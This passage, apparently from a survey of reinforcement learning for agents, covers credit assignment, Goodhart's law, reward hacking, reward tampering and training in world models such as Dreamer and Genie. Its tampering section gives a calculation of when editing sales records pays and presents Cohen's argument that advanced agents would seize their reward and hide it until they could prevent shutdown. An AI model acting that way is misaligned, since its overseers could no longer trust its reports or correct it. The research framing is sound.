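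Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, add evidence from two shorter timescales to the final result. The short-term signal $c^{\text{fb}}_t$ is +1 if the environment's reply to an action indicates progress ("You open ..."), −1 if it indicates failure ("Nothing happens"), and 0 otherwise. The medium-term signal $c^{\text{hist}}_t$ is negative if the last few steps all failed or brought no progress. Together they set a weight that multiplies the step's ordinary return $R_t$:

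$$\tilde{R}_t = w_t R_t, \qquad w_t = \text{clip}\big(1 + \lambda(\alpha\, c^{\text{fb}}_t + \beta\, c^{\text{hist}}_t),\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\big)$$

Huo and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, and the values that scored best were $\lambda = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$. With these values, a step that makes progress has a weight of 1.6, and a step that ends a run of failures has a weight of 0.08, before the limits apply.

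On ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 92.0% to 95.3%. Removing either signal lowered the rate to about 91%, slightly worse than with no reweighting. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so it is hard to know how much each signal contributes. The method also does nothing for the good steps in a failed attempt with a return of zero, because multiplying zero by 1.6 still gives zero.

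*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, in proportions that depend on how improbable each response was under the model. It reports the best average success rates of the methods it compares on ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) summarises other methods. Some have a language model judge which steps mattered in a finished attempt, and others train a second network to estimate how promising each step is.

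These methods can help an agent learn more from each outcome, but the clues they use are also proxies. An agent could collect encouraging replies by opening cupboards it doesn't need to open. An agent running a real shop would rarely get such clear replies, because a customer who dislikes a price usually leaves without saying why.

### Noise and rare events

An outcome that arrives promptly may still be mostly luck. Suppose the shop sells online and wants to know whether a new advert works better than the old one. Let $p$ be the share of views that lead to a response, and $d$ the absolute difference the owner wants to detect. To have about an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each advert needs roughly

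$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

views. The 16 comes from the size of chance differences. The gap between two measured rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, and 80% power requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling it gives about 16.

If 2% of views lead to a click and the new advert improves this by 5%, to 2.1%, then $d = 0.001$ and each advert needs about 314,000 views. If only 0.1% of views lead to a purchase, the same 5% improvement is a difference of 0.00005, and each advert needs about 6.4 million views. At 100,000 views a day per advert, the test takes just over three days using clicks and 64 days using purchases. An agent learns from the same noisy comparisons, although it doesn't run significance tests, so rare outcomes slow it down in much the same way.

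This is a strong reason to reward clicks, as Meta did when it trained a language model to write adverts. But clicks can rise while sales fall, and the owner may not notice. Suppose the new advert attracts 5% more clicks, but from less interested people, so that each click is 10% less likely to end in a sale. Sales fall by 5.5%. After 314,000 views per advert, the owner will probably have enough data to detect the rise in clicks, but far too little to detect the fall in sales. She can expect about 297 sales instead of 314, a gap of 17, when chance alone typically produces gaps of about 25.

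### Causes outside the agent's control

Some of the luck has causes that designers can identify. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes how to split the reward into a part that the agent can influence and a part that it can't, and train only on the first. Suppose the shop's daily profit varies with a standard deviation of £30 because of the weather and £10 because of everything that depends on the agent. If the two are independent, the total variance is 900 + 100 = 1,000. Subtracting the weather's effect leaves 100, so the agent needs about a tenth as many days to judge a policy equally precisely. The paper's algorithms for separating the two parts could speed up learning considerably on several test problems.

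Outside causes do more harm when they also influence the action, because then more data doesn't help. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that can be applied to the shop. The owner puts out a sale sign only on days when a tour coach is due, and on all of them, which is half of all days. The shop sells out every day, and the records don't mention coaches. If the coach passengers buy only because of the sign, while locals would buy with or without it, the sign raises the chance of selling out by 50 percentage points on average. If the passengers would buy anyway and the sign would put the locals off, it lowers the chance by 50 points. The records are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them whether the sign helps or hurts.

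The cleanest remedy is to replay the same morning with and without the sign. Zhang shows that such paired comparisons give an unbiased estimate if everything relevant is restored, including anything nobody recorded. This is feasible in a simulator. In a real shop, the owner could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to put out the sign, so that it is no longer correlated with the coaches, but she would have to accept some bad decisions to get the data.

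### Too few trials, and trials nobody should run

There is usually only one shop or power plant to learn on, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that results can take months in areas such as drug treatment. So developers often turn to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data without acting during training. To judge a new policy $\pi$ from records made under an old policy $\pi_B$, they can weight each recorded stretch by how much more likely the new policy was to act that way:

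$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the owner charged £9 on a random tenth of days, she gives each of those days a weight of 10 when she evaluates a policy of always charging £9. This works for effects that appear within a day. But a full week at £9 gets a weight of ten million, because she could expect only one week in ten million to have that price every day. Slow effects, such as regulars gradually leaving, are therefore the hardest to estimate from records, although they are a main reason to use reinforcement learning. Developers can instead fit a world model to the records, but the model's errors then affect what the agent learns.

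Trying things out has its own limits. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, so designers often add constraints to the goal:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the return, $C^k(\pi)$ is the expected cost of kind $k$, such as jars spoiled by an overheated storeroom, and $V_k$ is the most the owner will accept. To stay within these limits, the agent must predict the costs, which is hard because the records of a well-run system contain few accidents. Even after a thousand days without an accident, the risk could still be about 0.3% a day. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that operators often take safety limits for granted and never write them down. Some algorithms learn to obey the limits but break them during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

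The world also changes while an agent learns. Pumps wear out and the sensors in a cooling plant drift, and some conditions, such as customers' moods, are never visible to the agent. One response is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result across a set of possible worlds, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that this tends to make agents too cautious. Change also makes noise a bigger problem. If the owner needs 64 days of purchase data and a rival changes its prices every month, the market will have changed before she has her result.

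### Goodhart's law

Even a quick and precise measurement can omit part of the goal. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that teams that train an agent on one metric discover others they also need to protect. They recommend reporting each part of the reward separately and checking results for the worst-off users as well as the average. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), cited by Skalse and colleagues, showed that optimising a reward that covers only some of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Their result assumes that returns diminish and that each further gain requires giving up more of everything else.

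The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than ordinary error. Let the measure be $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an independent error with mean zero. If both follow normal distributions and $\mu$ is the average, then

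$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\,(M - \mu)$$

Suppose the owner tries a hundred pricing schemes for a week each and keeps the one with the highest profit, which beat the average by £100. If luck causes as much of the variation in profit as the quality of the schemes does, she should expect the scheme to beat the average by only £50 in later weeks. It is still a good choice, because schemes with higher profits in the trial are better on average.

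The results are worse if large errors are more common than large real improvements. Suppose one scheme in a hundred triggers a fault in the till that adds £10,000 to the recorded profit. If the owner searches through thousands of schemes, her top ten will all trigger the fault, and their real profits will be no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that aren't independent of the goal. A check on a few ordinary schemes would probably miss the fault, so a good correlation in a small test is weak evidence that a measure will still track the goal under heavy optimisation.

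In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour out of the range where the proxy worked, as when the agent sells honey for a penny a jar. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the agent will then write longer answers that are no more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure. This could be customers who abandon their online baskets because they have noticed that the agent then offers a discount, or the agent itself. According to the 2022 paper, its own models were too weak to game the measure, and its results might not hold for stronger ones.

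### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Under the strict definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise it and lower the true reward. A lottery shows why almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. In this example, every policy gets two scores from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, one for jars sold and one for profit, and the same policies come out best and worst on both scales. A middling policy scores 60 for jars and 40 for profit. Another policy tosses a coin at the start and follows either the best policy or the worst one, so it scores 50 on average on both scales. Switching from the coin toss to the middling policy raises sales and lowers profit. The owner can construct such a lottery whenever a policy has two different scores, so only a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as profit does would be safe. This result still holds if the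 owner considers only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, some useful, unhackable proxy always exists, though it may not be the one the designer has. Small differences in value can decide whether a rough proxy is safe. In the paper's example, a robot can clean or leave each of three rooms, and it earns the same reward for each room it cleans. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, it isn't, because the robot would clean the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) rather than the kitchen alone.

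For most purposes this strict test is too demanding, since it counts reversals that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* instead compares the agent with a base policy, such as the way people already do the job. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a correlated proxy $\tilde{r}$ is hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

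which means that the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the owner makes £300 a week and an agent rewarded for jars sold makes £310, it isn't reward hacking by this definition, even if £400 was possible. This is also something that a field trial can check, as long as it measures profit as well as jars.

One such check isn't enough, because the true reward can rise along with the proxy for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the finished policy before using it.

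### Tampering with the measurement

The agent receives only a measurement of the outcome, and it may be able to change that measurement. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between altering the function that computes the reward and altering its input. Putting a fitness tracker on a paint shaker, as in Byrnes's example, alters the input.

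A simple calculation shows why this could pay. Suppose honest work brings a recorded profit of £40 a day. The agent could instead spend $k$ days earning nothing while it finds a way to edit the sales records, which would then show £1,000 a day for ever. Tampering brings the higher return if

$$\gamma^k \cdot \frac{1000}{1-\gamma} > \frac{40}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma^k > 0.04$$

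Up to 30 days of preparation are worthwhile at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only up to four days at $\gamma = 0.5$. Once the agent controls the records, the real profit doesn't appear in the inequality. A designer can make tampering less attractive by protecting the records better or by lowering $\gamma$ so that later rewards count for less, but a more accurate till wouldn't help.

An agent can also find such a trick without planning to. In a 2017 experiment that Skalse and colleagues mention, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled its reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the examples of tampering known at the time "somewhat contrived" and suggested that good software design might prevent the problem.

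Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that very advanced agents would do it deliberately. On the podcast Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward fits two explanations: that it depends on the state of the world, or that it depends on what the camera sees. An agent could find out by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the camera explanation is right. The conclusion that such an agent would take control of its reward, and of anything that might threaten it, rests on six assumptions:

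1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works, including where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts on them rationally.
3. It isn't strongly biased from the start against the camera explanation.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why the agent couldn't take control of its reward, it probably could.
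6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Cohen discusses how each assumption might fail in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. An agent that has only seen chessboards might well be biased towards "reward comes from winning", which breaks the third assumption. An agent that cares only about the near future has little to gain from experiments, which breaks the fourth. The fifth may fail if developers lock the agent and its operator in a sealed room for each round of training. Cohen expects few developers to take such precautions by accident. He gives a 10% chance, which he considers generous, that every very advanced agent built without regard to the problem will happen to break at least one assumption. These odds are personal guesses and apply only to agents capable of taking over the world.

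The most basic doubt is whether trained agents would care about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish would therefore learn to recognise and collect rubbish, not to want reward. Cohen replies with an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of success, work out what produces it, and do that. Cohen considers this deliberate reward-seeking. Critics answer that a player can learn from the score without wanting points from cheating. Cohen's example shows that a capable agent would need to understand where its rewards come from, but not that it would choose to manipulate the measurement instead of achieving the real outcome.

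If Cohen is right, Byrnes's worry about agents that behave well only while people watch them applies here too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people would shut down an agent they caught tampering, so a smart one would wait until it could prevent a shutdown, and the honey shop's books would look normal until then.

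## Training agents inside world models: games, robots and vehicles

Slow results, bad luck and serious mistakes matter less if an agent can practise in a learned model that predicts the results of its actions. Researchers have trained agents this way since 1990, first for simple mazes, then for video games and robots. The model also predicts the rewards during practice, so the agent should be judged by how well it does in the real environment.

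### From Dyna to MuZero

Sutton proposed the basic method in 1990 under the name Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimates as in ordinary Q-learning and stores what happened in a model. It then picks situations it has met before, uses the model to look up what followed, and applies the same update to these imagined steps. A Dyna agent in the honey shop could run thousands of updates overnight, so it would need far fewer real days to learn how a price affects later profit. In a maze example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route, while an agent that added 50 imagined updates per real step needed three.

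Dyna's original model was a table, which doesn't work for images. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and another to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They trained a small policy entirely on these predictions to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, and it then did well in the real game.

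MuZero followed in 2019. It chooses each move by searching possible continuations in its learned model, then trains its policy to choose the moves that ranked best in the search. Because the model doesn't reconstruct the board, it may discard information needed for a different goal.

### How Dreamer learns

Danijar Hafner and various colleagues have developed Dreamer, a series of agents that train their policies on imagined rollouts. Its basic loop has five steps:

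1. An encoder network compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent state.
2. A dynamics network learns from recorded experience to predict the next latent state and the reward that follow from an action.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy chooses actions and the dynamics network predicts their consequences.
4. The policy and the value function learn from these imagined rollouts.
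5. The agent tries the new policy in the real environment and adds the results to its records.

A rollout covers only a small part of most tasks (15 steps in Dreamer 3), so the value function has to estimate the rest. Dreamer combines the two sources in a target for each imagined step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v_{t+1}$ is the value function's estimate for the next state. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets compared with that estimate. At the last imagined state, the target is the value function's estimate.

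Suppose the honey agent imagines charging £8 on Monday and making a £30 profit. The value function estimates Tuesday's value at £320. The rollout continues with a £50 profit on Tuesday and an estimated value of £310 for Wednesday, which gives Tuesday a value of 50 + 0.9 × 310 = £329. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the agent uses the average of £320 and £329, so Monday's target is 30 + 0.9 × 324.50 = £322.05. If the value function's estimate for Monday was £310, charging £8 did better than expected, so training makes that price more likely.

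In *DayDreamer* (2022), Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues ran this loop on four physical robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that Dreamer 3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Every Dreamer 3 agent the researchers trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps.

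### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft players have to gather materials and make a series of better tools before they can mine a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) made the task harder for their agent, Dreamer 4, by training it only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the game itself. They chose this restriction because letting a half-trained policy control a physical robot is unsafe.

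Training has three phases. In the first, the encoder learns to compress video frames, and a dynamics network with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Like many image generators, this network starts with random noise and turns it into a picture. It uses only four passes per frame, compared with 64 or more for typical models of this kind, so it can produce 21 frames a second on one graphics chip. Each predicted frame becomes an input for later ones, so small errors can build up. To train the network to handle imperfect frames, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier ones.

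In the second phase, the network also learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. The rewards come from the recordings, which show when a player completed a task. Two precautions keep the predictions from becoming too optimistic. The part that predicts frames has no access to the current task, because it might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when someone is looking for them. It also learns from a random sample of all the recordings rather than only from successful ones.

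The policy trains on imagined rollouts only in the third phase. Regardless of the size of the difference, an action becomes more probable if its target is above the value function's estimate and less probable if it is below. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people.

In 1,000 tests of an hour each in the real game, the agent obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond without practising in the game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of the tests, compared with 11% for an agent based on Google's Gemma 3 model that learned by imitation alone. VPT, an earlier imitation agent from OpenAI, had learned from about 100 times as much video but rarely got further than making sticks.

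The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after the third phase, because only the imagined practice differs. This practice raised the success rate and made the agent faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. However, in the tests Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to a diamond, so the result doesn't show that it could have worked out the sequence itself.

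They also tested the world model directly by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of the game. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Developers may not need many recordings that include actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all their video but supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it. The model still gained 85% or 100% of the accuracy that full action data provides, depending on the measure. This matters because the web has plenty of video, but very little of it comes with a record of the actions that produced what it shows.

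### Why small errors matter

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent learned to exploit errors in its world model. In some imagined games, it moved in ways that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, because the model had not learned exactly when they shoot. With the least random version of the model, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than a policy that moved at random. Making the model's predictions more random made such tricks unreliable. The best agent trained this way averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

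The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. Let $P$ be the real probabilities of moving from one state to the next under the policy, and $\hat P$ the model's. Suppose that in every state the L1 distance between the two, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, is at most $\varepsilon$. If a customer returns with a probability of 50% and the model predicts 50.5%, the differences for returning and not returning add up to 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly.

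The real value $V$ of a policy is the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so $V = r + \gamma P V$. In the model, $\hat V = r + \gamma \hat P \hat V$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V - \hat V = \gamma P (V - \hat V) + \gamma (P - \hat P)\hat V$$

The first term on the right is the error carried over from later steps. If $\Delta$ is the largest error in any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. The second term is the new error from a single wrong prediction. All values in $\hat V$ lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the midpoint of this range from every value doesn't affect the term. The values that remain are no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in either direction, so the new error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Therefore

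$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, it can reach 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent looks about ten times as far ahead, but the maximum error is 110 times as large, because there are more steps at which the model can go wrong and each mistake can affect more later steps.

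Real errors can come fairly close to this limit. For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterward. It has a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step, but the model predicts that it never will. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, the robot's predicted value is 10 and its true value is 9.57. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, the predicted value is 100 and the true value is 67.

The model's estimate may be up to $\Delta$ too high for the policy it ranks first and up to $\Delta$ too low for the truly best one, so an agent that follows the model can lose up to $2\Delta$. At Dreamer 4's discount rate of 0.997, with rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is about 333. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the limit on the error is about 554. Because this limit exceeds the highest possible value, the lemma guarantees nothing here, and only tests in the real game could show that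 the training had worked.

The lemma also requires the model to be accurate in every state the policy can reach. Developers usually measure the average error on recordings, which may contain hardly any examples of the states a new policy will reach. A model with a low average error can therefore still be badly wrong about cases that are rare in the recordings, such as honey priced at £30.

### Limiting exploitation

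One remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short and start each from a recorded situation, so that errors have little time to build up. The value function then has to estimate all the reward after the last imagined step, and that estimate can also be wrong.

Another is to train several models on the same data, an *ensemble*, and distrust predictions on which they disagree. A 2020 method called MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

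$$\tilde r = \hat r - \kappa\, u$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the models are and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Five demand models might agree to within £3 about the profit from honey at £8, but give anything from a £20 loss to a £300 profit at £30. The penalty makes £30 unattractive even if the average prediction is high. It fails when all five make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same sales records.

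The most direct way to correct a world model's errors is to collect new data. If the agent charges £30 and sells nothing, that result goes into the records and the next version of the model predicts it. DayDreamer's robots corrected their models this way. Dreamer 4 couldn't collect new data and relied mainly on staying close to human behaviour, which is safer but makes it harder to discover actions people wouldn't take.

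### Robots that practise in a learned model

Practice on a real robot is slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved most of this practice into a world model. Their two-armed robot had to sort coloured bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack and zip a backpack, and close a cardboard box around a cup.

The world model has two parts. One predicts what the robot's three cameras will show after a short sequence of actions. The other, a value model, estimates how close a scene is to success. The score for an action sequence is the average improvement over its $H$ predicted steps:

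$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current camera view and the $\hat o$ terms are predicted views. If the current scene has a value of 0.40 and the predicted ones average 0.46, the sequence scores +0.06. This way, the robot gets a reward without imagining the whole task, which would take it far beyond what the model can predict reliably.

At first the value model learned only how far through a recording each scene was. A model trained only this way tends to miss small failures, so Yang and colleagues also trained it on final results, with +1 for success and −1 for failure. The policy was trained on actions paired with their scores, and learned which actions go with high scores. In tests, the researchers had it generate actions with the highest score.

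They limited exploitation by imagining at most two action sequences in a row and by mixing recorded data into the training. In one comparison on brick sorting, the success rate was 5% when recordings made up 10% of the data, 50% when they made up 60%, and 30% when they made up 90%.

The main results come from 20 trials per task on the real robot:

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
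|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real robot (PPO) | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Learning from recorded attempts (RECAP) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Practice in the world model (RISE) | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Chance is unlikely to explain RISE's lead, because RISE did much better on all three tasks. If two methods were equally good, a gap as large as 17 successes against 10 would occur in about one comparison in 25. Extra training does not explain the lead either. Yang and colleagues trained RECAP for another 50,000 steps, and its success rate on brick sorting stayed between 30% and 50%, whereas RISE reached 85% with 9,000 additional steps.

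These are the strongest results here for practice in a world model, because the robot learned from predicted rewards and then succeeded with real objects. But people had recorded between 2,286 and 3,063 demonstrations for each of the three tasks, so the results don't show that a robot can learn a new skill from practice in a world model alone. Yang and colleagues also found that the model still produces physically impossible events in rare situations. Training the model took a week on 16 high-end graphics chips, plus about four days on eight chips for each task.

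### Separating an action's effect from luck

A world model can also help an agent learn from real experience. Suppose the honey shop charges £8 on a rainy Monday and makes a £30 profit. To judge the price, the agent imagines three other Mondays with different prices and different weather. The profits are £70, £25 and £55, an average of £50. Charging £8 looks £20 worse than the alternatives, although the rain caused the shortfall.

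*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *counterfactual world model*, which starts from what really happened and predicts what would have changed under a different action. In the shop example, it keeps the rain and the customers the same and changes only the price. If the three alternative prices bring in £27, £28 and £26, the credit for charging £8 is the actual £30 minus their average of £27, or +£3. This is the nearest a real shop can get to replaying the same morning. The training method based on this idea is called REINFORCE Look Back, after the classic REINFORCE algorithm.

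Such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one, because it can take the weather from the record and only has to learn what prices do, while an ordinary model also has to predict the weather. Kim and colleagues prove that their method gives correct results on average if the counterfactual predictions are exact. It also reduces the noise in training if luck affects all actions in much the same way. With four outcomes per comparison, it is enough for the shared part of the luck to vary at least 3.8 times as much as the part that changes the effect of the action. Rain that costs the shop £20 at any price meets this condition, but rain that makes customers care much more about price may not.

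They tested the idea on simple decision problems and on the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. To get counterfactuals, they trained an ordinary world model that turns random noise into the next frame. They then ran it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the real frame, and ran it forwards with that noise and a different action. The result showed the same obstacles, but with the dinosaur now jumping.

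Agents trained this way hit 3.77% of obstacles, compared with 7.89% for agents that used an ordinary world model. Much of the gain may be in reliability, because results varied far more between the 15 training runs with the ordinary model (a spread of 14.1 percentage points, against 1.15). The game also suits this method unusually well, because obstacles appear at random whatever the player does. In a shop, a rival may cut its prices because the agent did, and a model that treated the rival's prices as random would then give the wrong answer.

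### Generated worlds

Dreamer 4 and RISE each learned a model of one game or a few tasks. Google DeepMind's Genie models instead generate a new interactive world from a text description or an image. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS conference keynote, reports that the August 2025 model of that name produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes. The abstract presents training agents in unlimited simulated worlds as a main benefit.

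The first reported use of Genie 3 was for testing. DeepMind placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, in Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals to reach. In TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Google explains that Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goals. This precaution, also used in Dreamer 4, makes success more meaningful because the model couldn't simply generate the result the agent was meant to reach.

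In November 2025, DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on the language model Gemini. The agent practised in new worlds generated by the world model Genie 3, and DeepMind used the experience to train later versions. Gemini set the tasks and estimated the rewards, without any measurement of a real outcome.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the next version, Genie 4, in October 2026, with sound and more advanced physics. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. In an early robotics experiment, a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the scene unfolds. This does not train a robot's motor control, which would require the world to respond correctly to each small movement. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can change or drift, especially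 in longer sessions. Agents can therefore use it to practise short tasks, such as opening a door, but not long ones, such as running a shop.

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, adapted Genie 3 into the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The model generates camera images together with lidar, the laser measurements the cars use to judge distance. Engineers can control the car's actions, the scene's layout and the conditions, and can turn a dashcam video into a simulation. They use it to simulate events that cars rarely meet, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Reports describe this as preparing the cars, which could mean training the driving software, testing it or both.

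A generated world is most useful for simulating rare events, but those simulations are also the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a simulated lane change with millions of real ones, but it has very few real encounters with elephants for comparison. If a car handles a simulated elephant badly, engineers have found a possible weakness to investigate, but they learn less from a good result because a real elephant might move differently.

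### Learned or conventional simulators

Engineers call the drop in performance from simulation to reality the *sim-to-real gap*. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes a case where the gap was small. The robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in a conventional simulator, which produced years' worth of practice in a few hours. The policy then worked on a real robot without changes. Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

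Conventional simulators work well for walking because engineers know the robot's shape and weight, and the physics of feet on firm ground is fairly simple. A soft object such as a backpack is much harder to describe in equations. Paxton (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, attributes the lack of strong results from reinforcement learning in robots that handle objects to the difficulty of simulating such tasks accurately. A world model can learn how cloth behaves from video, without hand-written equations.

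In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder is highly confident that conventional simulators will win. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated people and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. He argues that people can't correct a robot by hand for every new task, so it needs to practise, preferably in a conventional simulator built from real scenes.

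There are good reasons to agree with him. A conventional simulator records the exact position of every object, so a program can check whether the brick is in the right bin without relying on a value model's estimate. Thousands of copies can run in parallel. In a simulator, a door that the robot closed an hour ago stays closed, whereas Dreamer 4's model has no access to anything older than 9.6 seconds. Engineers can also vary the friction or the weight of an object during training, so that the policy doesn't depend on a single guess about either.

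The main drawback has been the work of building each simulated scene. The start-up World Labs, which acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, is trying to reduce that work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one real task into many controllable simulations, where robots can train before returning to the real task. If this works for soft objects as well as rigid ones, learned models will lose much of their advantage.

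Sutton's objection that any simulation is tiny compared with the world applies to both kinds. A high score in either shows that a policy would do well if the simulator were right, but more practice in the simulator can't show whether it is right. If the honey shop has never charged more than £9, the agent can run it for a thousand simulated years without finding out whether anyone would pay £12. The same limit applies to world models that predict text for language-model agents.

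A test in the real environment shows only how an agent performs under the conditions tested. Minecraft's rules were the same in the recordings and in the tests, so Dreamer 4 never had to adapt to a change in them. RISE's robot worked with the same kinds of objects it had practised on. A shop's customers change their habits and react to the agent, so old records are less reliable for predicting what they will do than for predicting how a game or a cardboard box will behave.

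## World models for language-model agents

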